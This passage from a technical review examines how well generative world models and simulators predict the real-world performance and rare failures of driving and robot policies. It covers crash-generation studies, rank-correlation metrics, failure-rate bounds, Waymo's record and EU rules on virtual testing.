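| nuScenes, rule-based | 7.3% / 8.0% | 14.0% / 14.7% | 24.1% / 31.1% |

The last column is a share of time, and the others are shares of runs. CrashDojo produced about as many of the intended collisions as SAFE-SIM, or more, with fewer side effects. On nuScenes, its cars still spent almost a quarter of their time partly off the road, although this includes cars that started outside the mapped road.

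Counting all collisions would give much higher rates than counting only those with the chosen car. On nuPlan, the rule-based planners hit some vehicle in 59% of CrashDojo's runs but hit the chosen car in fewer than 10%. PDM-Closed had a collision in 52 of 100 runs but hit the chosen car in only one. Every car except the ego vehicle and the chosen one replays its recording and can't give way, which probably explains many of the other collisions. A tester who wants to know how a planner handles cut-ins has to count collisions with the car that cuts in.

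### World models that avoid the crash

The simulator must also show a crash when one would happen, but world models trained on ordinary driving tend to generate safe endings instead. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a November 2026 study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured how strong this bias is. For each of 100 dashcam recordings of real collisions, the researchers gave each model one frame from shortly before the impact and the path the camera car then drove, and watched the generated videos.

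When generation started half a second before the impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases, respectively. The camera car often slowed down or left its assigned path. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace so the gap never closed, or a van in the way faded from view.

The researchers trained what they call a neutral world model on a roughly even mix of routine driving and accident videos. Their training loss gives extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users, because a small, fast-moving car otherwise contributes little to the total error. This model generated the collision in 86% of cases. It also generated a collision in 8% of 50 uneventful dashcam clips, compared with 2% for each of the older models. No model generated collisions in more than 1% of 100 nuScenes clips. The models differ in more than their training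 videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accident footage.

A second experiment tested whether the better predictions led to better choices. In 200 difficult NAVSIM scenes, two policies proposed different paths, and only one path succeeded. Each world model generated a video for each path, and the path with the higher score on a reward similar to PDMS was chosen. The chosen paths had an average PDMS of 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model. Always choosing the better path would have given 0.959.

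For the real-vehicle test, a safety operator drove an electric van at low speed while a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart crossed its path. The researchers took ten moments from each of six trials, had the world models choose between braking and driving on, and counted the operator's action as correct.

| Model | Before the dummy crosses | While it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |

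All three of the neutral model's errors were decisions to brake slightly too early. The result is encouraging for a model that had not been trained on footage from this van, but there were only six staged trials, and moments from the same trial are not independent. The model also never controlled the van, and it needs about 23 seconds to generate one 25-frame video.

### From hard scenarios to failures per trip

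Suppose a policy crashes in 5% of generated cut-ins. It does not crash on 5% of its trips, because the generator puts a cut-in into every run and real traffic rarely produces one. If such a cut-in occurs on 1 in 100,000 trips, this cause contributes

1/100,000 × 0.05 = 5 failures per 10 million trips

A full estimate sums this product over every kind of danger, so a kind that nobody generates adds nothing, however common it is on the road.

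The calculation is valid only if the generated cut-ins match real ones. Suppose they differ only in how often the gap is small:

| Gap | Share of real cut-ins | Share of generated cut-ins | Policy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 metres | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| 4 to 12 metres | 10% | 50% | 9% |

The policy fails 5% of the generated cut-ins but would fail only 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8% of real ones. Cut-ins would therefore cause 1.8 failures per 10 million trips rather than the estimated 5. If real cut-ins were tighter than the generated ones, the estimate would be too low.

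Importance weighting corrects for a known mismatch. Each generated situation x gets the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability among real cut-ins and q its probability under the generator. The corrected failure rate over N runs is

(1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example, the wide gaps get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the narrow ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which gives 1.8% again.

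Estimating how often a policy would crash in real traffic requires a generator that can produce every situation that occurs in reality, with a known probability. SaFeR doesn't do this as it stands, because it always picks the closest approach that leaves an escape, which excludes most ordinary cut-ins. For CounterScene, Jing and colleagues generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous. If each version had the same independent chance of a collision, a 1.6% chance would be enough to produce their 22.7% collision rate. These choices make sense for finding weaknesses in a policy, but they mean the results can't be read as real-world frequencies.

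The evidence for plausibility is also inconclusive. Cui and colleagues compare the threat's speeds and accelerations with recorded ones, but a generator could match both and still produce far too many narrow gaps. A direct test would compare gaps, closing speeds and other drivers' reactions in generated and recorded cut-ins. If cut-ins occur on 1 in 100,000 trips, a fleet needs 10 million trips to record about 100 of them. Simulating more cut-ins can't replace those recordings, because a thousand runs already estimate the 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, a smaller error than the mismatch in the example.

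Faulty simulated traffic can cause failures that the policy is not responsible for. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) point out that the best traffic models in Waymo's 2024 competition had collision rates of about 4%, in scenes where the recorded drivers rarely or never collided. If such errors caused 4 percentage points of the 5% failure rate in the cut-in test, the policy itself would account for only 1 failure per 10 million trips. Their own traffic models, trained by self-play, had a collision rate of 0.44% in 10,000 unseen scenes but still crashed about once every 10 kilometres.

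The frequency of cut-ins also depends on the policy. A car that keeps a long gap to the vehicle ahead gives other drivers more room to move in, so a rate of 1 in 100,000 taken from human driving may be wrong for a more cautious policy.

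## Whether simulated scores predict performance in the world

A simulated score might predict three things about policies in the world: their ranking, their success rates, or how often they have rare, serious failures. Most of the published evidence is about ranking. A simulator can rank policies correctly and still overstate how often each one succeeds. It can also predict success rates to within a few percentage points without ever showing an accident that happens once in a million miles. Anyone who cites a simulated score as evidence of safety therefore has to say which of the three it predicts.

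### Correlation, rank and the cost of a wrong order

Suppose engineers test four robot policies both in a simulator and on a real robot.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 30% | 55% |
| C | 50% | 70% |
| D | 70% | 85% |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly but overstates every success rate, by 22.5 points on average. The usual measure of agreement, the Pearson correlation r, does not register this error. If sᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, ŝᵢ its simulated rate, and m and m̂ are the two averages, then

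r = Σ(sᵢ − m)(ŝᵢ − m̂) / √(Σ(sᵢ − m)² × Σ(ŝᵢ − m̂)²)

The correlation r equals 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, however steep or high the line is. In the example, each simulated rate is three quarters of the real rate plus 32.5 percentage points, so r is exactly 1.

Rank correlation, or Spearman's ρ, uses only the order. For K policies without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (K(K² − 1))

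where dᵢ is the difference between a policy's real rank and its simulated rank. This is also 1 in the example. If the simulator swapped the scores of C and D, ρ would fall to 0.8. It would fall just as far if C and D really succeeded 69% and 70% of the time, although choosing the wrong one would then hardly matter.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the size of the mistake into account. For each policy, the calculation finds the largest real gap to any policy that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps:

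MMRV = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| × vᵢⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator gets the order of i and j wrong and 0 otherwise. Swapping C and D gives (0 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.10 with the rates in the table, but only 0.005 if the two policies are one point apart. For the original simulator MMRV is 0, so only a direct comparison of the rates reveals the 22.5 points.

### RoboWorld and the RoboArena leaderboard

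Testing policies on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier policy for which 2,500 test runs took 100 hours of human work. Researchers therefore want to run policies inside a generative world model and have a visual judge score the videos.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on tests with real robot arms. They started eight policies from the opening camera images of real RoboArena tests and ran them in closed loop, with each policy responding to generated images for 30 seconds. The 4,186 rollouts amount to about 35 hours of robot time and took 100 hours of computing on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. GPT-4o scored each rollout from 0 to 5. The policies' scores correlated with the leaderboard at r = 0.989 and ρ = 0.970. With eight policies, swapping one pair of neighbours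 would give a ρ of 0.976, so the order was almost the same as the leaderboard's.

Jeon and colleagues compared points from 0 to 5 with leaderboard scores, which use a different scale, so the comparison does not test success rates. When they used the simulated success rate instead of the points, r fell to 0.901 and ρ to 0.922.

Points work better than a pass-or-fail judgment because they give partial credit when the generated video breaks down. Scenes usually stay stable until the robot touches an object, which may then dissolve or change shape. A pass-or-fail judge would count that as a policy failure. The scoring guide instead gives 3 points if the video breaks down at the moment of contact and 4 if it breaks down later in the manipulation. GPT-4o assesses the task from two fixed cameras and uses the wrist camera, where most of the flaws appear, only to find errors in the video. Also using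 the wrist camera to judge success lowered ρ to 0.862.

Partial credit can also hide differences in skill that a test should measure. If the video breaks down when the gripper closes, a policy that grasps well and one that fumbles every grasp can get the same 3 points. Jeon and colleagues compared the scoring methods on the same eight policies they used for the main result, so if they chose the method from that comparison, 0.989 is somewhat inflated.

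The judge, GPT-4o, also scored about 100 rollouts roughly one point higher on average than people did, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had changed. If it overscores every policy by the same amount, the correlation is unaffected, as in the four-policy example. The correlation depends somewhat on the choice of judge, since r was 0.944 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to look like places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel or an operating room. Across 746 of these edited images, the policies' scores still correlated with the ordinary leaderboard at 0.970. Nobody ran the real robots in those places, so this shows only that a new background barely changed the simulated ranking. A simulator that left out what makes a mine tunnel difficult could produce the same correlation.

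### Predicting success rates from recorded actions

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on success rates. It uses six policies that had each attempted the same 90 RoboArena sessions on real robots. For each attempt, a world model called HF-WM generated a video from the session's first image and the actions the policy had sent to the robot. GPT-5 then judged whether the video showed a success.

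The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 points on average, with r = 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. The model's only ranking error was to predict a tie between two policies whose real results differed by one session in 90, or 1.1 points. The standard MMRV formula counts this tie against only one of the six policies, which gives 0.011/6 = 0.002.

This was an easier test than RoboWorld's, because the policies never acted in the simulator. If a real gripper missed and the policy tried again, the recorded actions include the second attempt, which makes the failure easier to reproduce. In closed loop, the policy would have to notice the miss in a generated image. The method also needs actions from a real run, whose outcome is already known. The result is good evidence that HF-WM predicts the consequences of actions, but it does not show that the model can replace real tests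 of a new policy.

Accurate averages also don't guarantee useful predictions about single attempts. In a separate experiment on 90 simulated tasks, a policy proposed four short sequences of actions at each step. HF-WM predicted the result of each, Robometer scored the predictions, and the robot carried out the sequence with the highest score. This raised the success rate only from 27.8% to 30.0%.

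In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) also found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. They used a two-armed robot on tasks that included routing a rope and sweeping a pile of objects, and compared policies from several stages of training. This comparison is closer to how developers would use such a simulator, since they often have to decide which saved version of a policy to keep.

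### Successes imagined after failed grasps

World models sometimes show a grasp succeeding when the real one fails, as in the example from WoVR. These errors make policies look better than they are, especially weak policies, because they miss most often.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Four policies made 240 attempts at three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a physics simulator: hitting a block with a hammer, handing over a block and placing a pair of shoes. Two world models then generated videos from the recorded actions. People judged whether each video showed a success, without knowing which model had made it.

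| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 of 96 | 11 of 96 |
| Error in the overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Average gap over 24 groups of 10 attempts | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Pearson correlation over the groups | 0.860 | 0.964 |

DreamTrue's overall success rate is almost exact because its errors, 12 in one direction and 11 in the other, nearly cancel out. They cancel less well within individual groups, each of which is one policy on one task at one difficulty. A straight line fitted to Ctrl-World's results gives a success rate of about 9% to a policy that always fails and about 100% to one that always succeeds.

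To reduce imagined successes, Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that some grasps would miss, generated videos of the altered movements, and trained the world model with a reward for avoiding visible defects, which came from a network trained on human labels. On 160 altered movements of a real type of robot, the share of videos with implausible contact fell from 48.1% to 6.3%. The best competing model, GE-Sim 2.0, had 7.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Li and colleagues warn that a network given only images may also reward a video that looks right but is physically wrong, especially when something blocks the view.

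HF-WM was trained similarly, with one reward for following the given actions and another for physical plausibility. When Tu and colleagues used only the plausibility reward, the model tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved, or motion that contradicted the actions. The plausibility reward was mis-specified in the same way as a driving reward that favours a parked car, because a still scene contains no implausible contact.

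Visual quality is a poor guide to a simulator's value as a test. Ma and colleagues took 324,000 short simulated segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition, assembled them into runs, and had people score the runs. A run gets 2 or 3 points if it ends as the real one did and 0 or 1 if it doesn't, with the higher score in each pair for a clean video, so a distorted video with the right ending outscores a clean one with the wrong ending. They concluded that a simulator's accuracy in following the robot's actions over a long run matters more than its short-term realism.

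### Simulators compared with other simulators

Like DreamTrue's test of policies, the test in *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a physics simulator in place of reality. The researchers ran eight versions of one policy from the same 300 starting points in the LIBERO simulator and in their world model, PrimeSim. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3 to 85.0%. PrimeSim ranked all eight versions in the same order as LIBERO. The two sets of success rates had a correlation of r = 0.99 and differed by 2.8 percentage points on average and by no more than 7 for any version.

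A second world model in the same study had an r of 0.91 but underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. They succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of attempts in LIBERO but scored 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% in this model. The best policy came last of the three, so a developer who used this model to choose a version for release would have rejected it.

Davies and colleagues also trained a policy with GRPO inside PrimeSim for 200 steps. Its success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, while PrimeSim's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. The policy apparently did not learn to exploit PrimeSim's errors in this short run. However, neither gain was measured on a real arm, and LIBERO may also model friction or contact inaccurately.

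The studies differ enough that their correlations should not be compared directly.

| Study | Policies | Reference | Policy responds to generated images | r | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | Real robots | Yes | 0.989 | Different scales |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | Real robots | No | 0.983 | 2.4 points |
| Davies and colleagues | 8 | Physics simulator | Yes | 0.99 | 2.8 points |
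| Li and colleagues | 4, in 24 groups | Physics simulator | No | 0.964 | 7.1 points |

None of them combines real robots, a policy that responds to generated images, and a comparison of success rates on the same scale.

### How much six or eight policies can show

If the six policies in the HF-WM study were a random sample from a population with roughly normal success rates, the 95% confidence interval for their correlation of 0.983 would be about 0.85 to 0.998. For RoboWorld's eight policies, it would be 0.94 to 0.998 using the points and 0.54 to 0.98 using plain success rates. These results make it very unlikely that the simulated scores are unrelated to real performance. However, the policies were not a random sample, because Jeon and colleagues used the ones whose developers had released them.

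The correlation also depends on how different the policies are. Suppose a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of ε, and the real success rates have a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are unrelated to the rates, the correlation is about

r = σ / √(σ² + ε²)

If a simulator's errors are 5 points, its scores correlate with real-world results at r = 0.97 for policies whose rates vary by 20 points, but at only 0.71 for policies whose rates vary by 5 points, even though it is equally accurate in both cases. Davies and colleagues deliberately chose policies of clearly different ability, which makes a high correlation easier to get. A developer choosing between two versions a few points apart should look at the typical error, not the correlation.

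The real success rates are uncertain too. A policy that succeeds in 45 of 90 sessions has a 95% interval of about 40 to 60%. HF-WM's gap of 2.4 points is smaller than this margin of about 10 points because the model reproduced the same 90 sessions, and a prediction for the next 90 could not be as precise.

### Driving scores and real roads

Driving researchers have compared scores for more policies, but mainly between simulators. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found an R² of 0.8 (an r of about 0.9) between NAVSIM's two-stage score and nuPlan's closed-loop score, which is good evidence that the NAVSIM score predicts how planners rank in nuPlan. A planner with good scores can still have a low success rate. Gao and colleagues found that models that planned well on recorded turns passed only 36% of turns when they had to drive them.

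A typical test gives much more information about average performance than about serious crashes, as a comparison in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* shows. The paper tests two policies in NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction simulator, on 574 scenes of 20 seconds each. One, Alpamayo 1.5, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model with about 10 billion parameters. The other has about 2 billion, and NVIDIA built it from the OmniDreams video model, so it reuses what that model learned about traffic.

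| Collisions | Alpamayo 1.5 | Policy built from OmniDreams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Front | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Side | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Rear | 5.3% | 3.0% |

The overall difference is probably real, though barely statistically significant if each scene counts as one independent trial. Rear collisions account for 2.3 points of the 2.7-point difference. Some of these may not be the policy's fault, because the simulated driver behind the car can fail to brake. The difference in frontal collisions is less than one scene in 574, which is too small to show which policy is less likely to drive into someone.

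NVIDIA also compares policies across the two simulators, NuRec and OmniDreams. If the rankings match, they are less likely to depend on the flaws of one renderer. However, both simulators run inside AlpaSim, and OmniDreams replaced only the renderer. If the simulated traffic gives way too readily or the brakes are too strong, both can produce the same wrong ranking.

Comparisons between simulated scores and driving on real roads are much scarcer. Huawei's Shanghai trial of World Engine compared only two policies, too few to establish a correlation. A proper study would need many policies, including bad ones, to drive the same public roads. Safety drivers would take over before most failures happened, so researchers would still have to estimate how many interventions prevented a crash.

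### What a run without failures proves

None of the robot studies tests rare failures, since even the best policy in the PrimeSim comparison failed 15% of the time. For failures that a test never shows, there is a simple limit on what the test can prove. If a policy fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

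(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a car's failure rate is below a limit of one per million miles, engineers need about 3 million miles without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million miles in total. A car whose failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million miles without a failure, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit has a 74% chance.

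If a policy passed all 574 of NVIDIA's scenes, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 0.5% per scene. Each scene lasts 20 seconds, so the policy could still crash about once an hour in traffic like the test's.

The calculation assumes that every mile is an independent trial with the same risk. Driving one quiet road repeatedly adds less evidence than driving many different roads. A software update also changes the policy, so the earlier miles count fully only if the update made nothing worse.

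Simulation makes millions of miles affordable, but the bound then applies to the simulated world. Suppose the simulator shows only a share q of the failures that would happen on the road. After n simulated miles without a failure, the bound on the real rate is

p ≤ 3 / (q × n)

The world model Vista, for example, reproduced 9% of the dashcam collisions. If that share applied to all of a policy's failures, the bound would be 33/n, and engineers would need 33 million simulated miles instead of 3 million. If a kind of failure never appears in the simulator, q is zero for that kind, and no number of simulated miles can bound its rate. Importance weighting doesn't correct this error, because it adjusts how often situations occur, not their outcomes in the simulator.

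Estimating q requires real examples of the serious failure, so a correlation across policies that often drop things is not enough. Those examples are scarce for the same reason that people want to simulate the failure.

### Waymo's road record

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for the company to measure injury crashes directly. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on which human driving counts as comparable, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference over so many miles.

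The same distance supports much weaker conclusions about deaths. In the United States, there is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below one per 100 million would take 300 million miles without a death, which is more than Waymo's analysis covers.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported that month. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, according to Carscoops, and had no fix yet for one.

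The incidents are compatible with the low injury rate, because a car that drives into a construction zone and hits nobody adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, however much danger it posed to the people working there. They do show that earlier testing, whatever it consisted of, had not made the cars reliable around freeway closures. An average over 270 million miles can hide such a weakness, because freeway closures make up a small part of the driving.

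These events can't show that simulation failed. Waymo may never have simulated such a closure, may have simulated it with cones and police cars that behaved unrealistically, or may have seen the fault and misjudged how often it would matter. Each mistake would need a different remedy. The low injury rate doesn't prove that Waymo's simulator is accurate either, since road testing, detailed maps and limits on where the cars may drive also contribute to safety.

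### Rules for virtual tests

European law treats a simulator as something that a manufacturer has to justify. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in 2022 for fully automated vehicles, allows virtual tests as part of the evidence for approval and sets out how to assess their credibility. The assessment covers five properties of the simulation tools:

- capability: what the tools can model, and with what risks
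- accuracy: how well they reproduce real data
- correctness: whether their data and algorithms are sound
- usability: whether the people who run them have the right training and procedures
- fitness for purpose: whether they suit the system under test and the conditions in which it will drive

A correlation between simulated and real results is mainly evidence of accuracy. A neural simulator must also suit the test it is used for, which is a harder requirement to meet. A model that predicts ordinary driving well may still be unsuitable for testing collisions, as Vista was.

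The regulation also gives an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take 30 million hours without a death, far more than any manufacturer can drive before approval. Manufacturers therefore have to rely partly on simulation and other indirect evidence, which makes the credibility of their tools very important.

UN Regulation No. 171 applies similar principles to systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. It has been in force since 2024 in countries that include the EU members but not the United States.

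American manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale, and the federal safety standards contain no comparable test of a simulator's credibility. Federal scrutiny of a driving policy therefore comes largely after the cars are on the road. The road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate defects and order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving.
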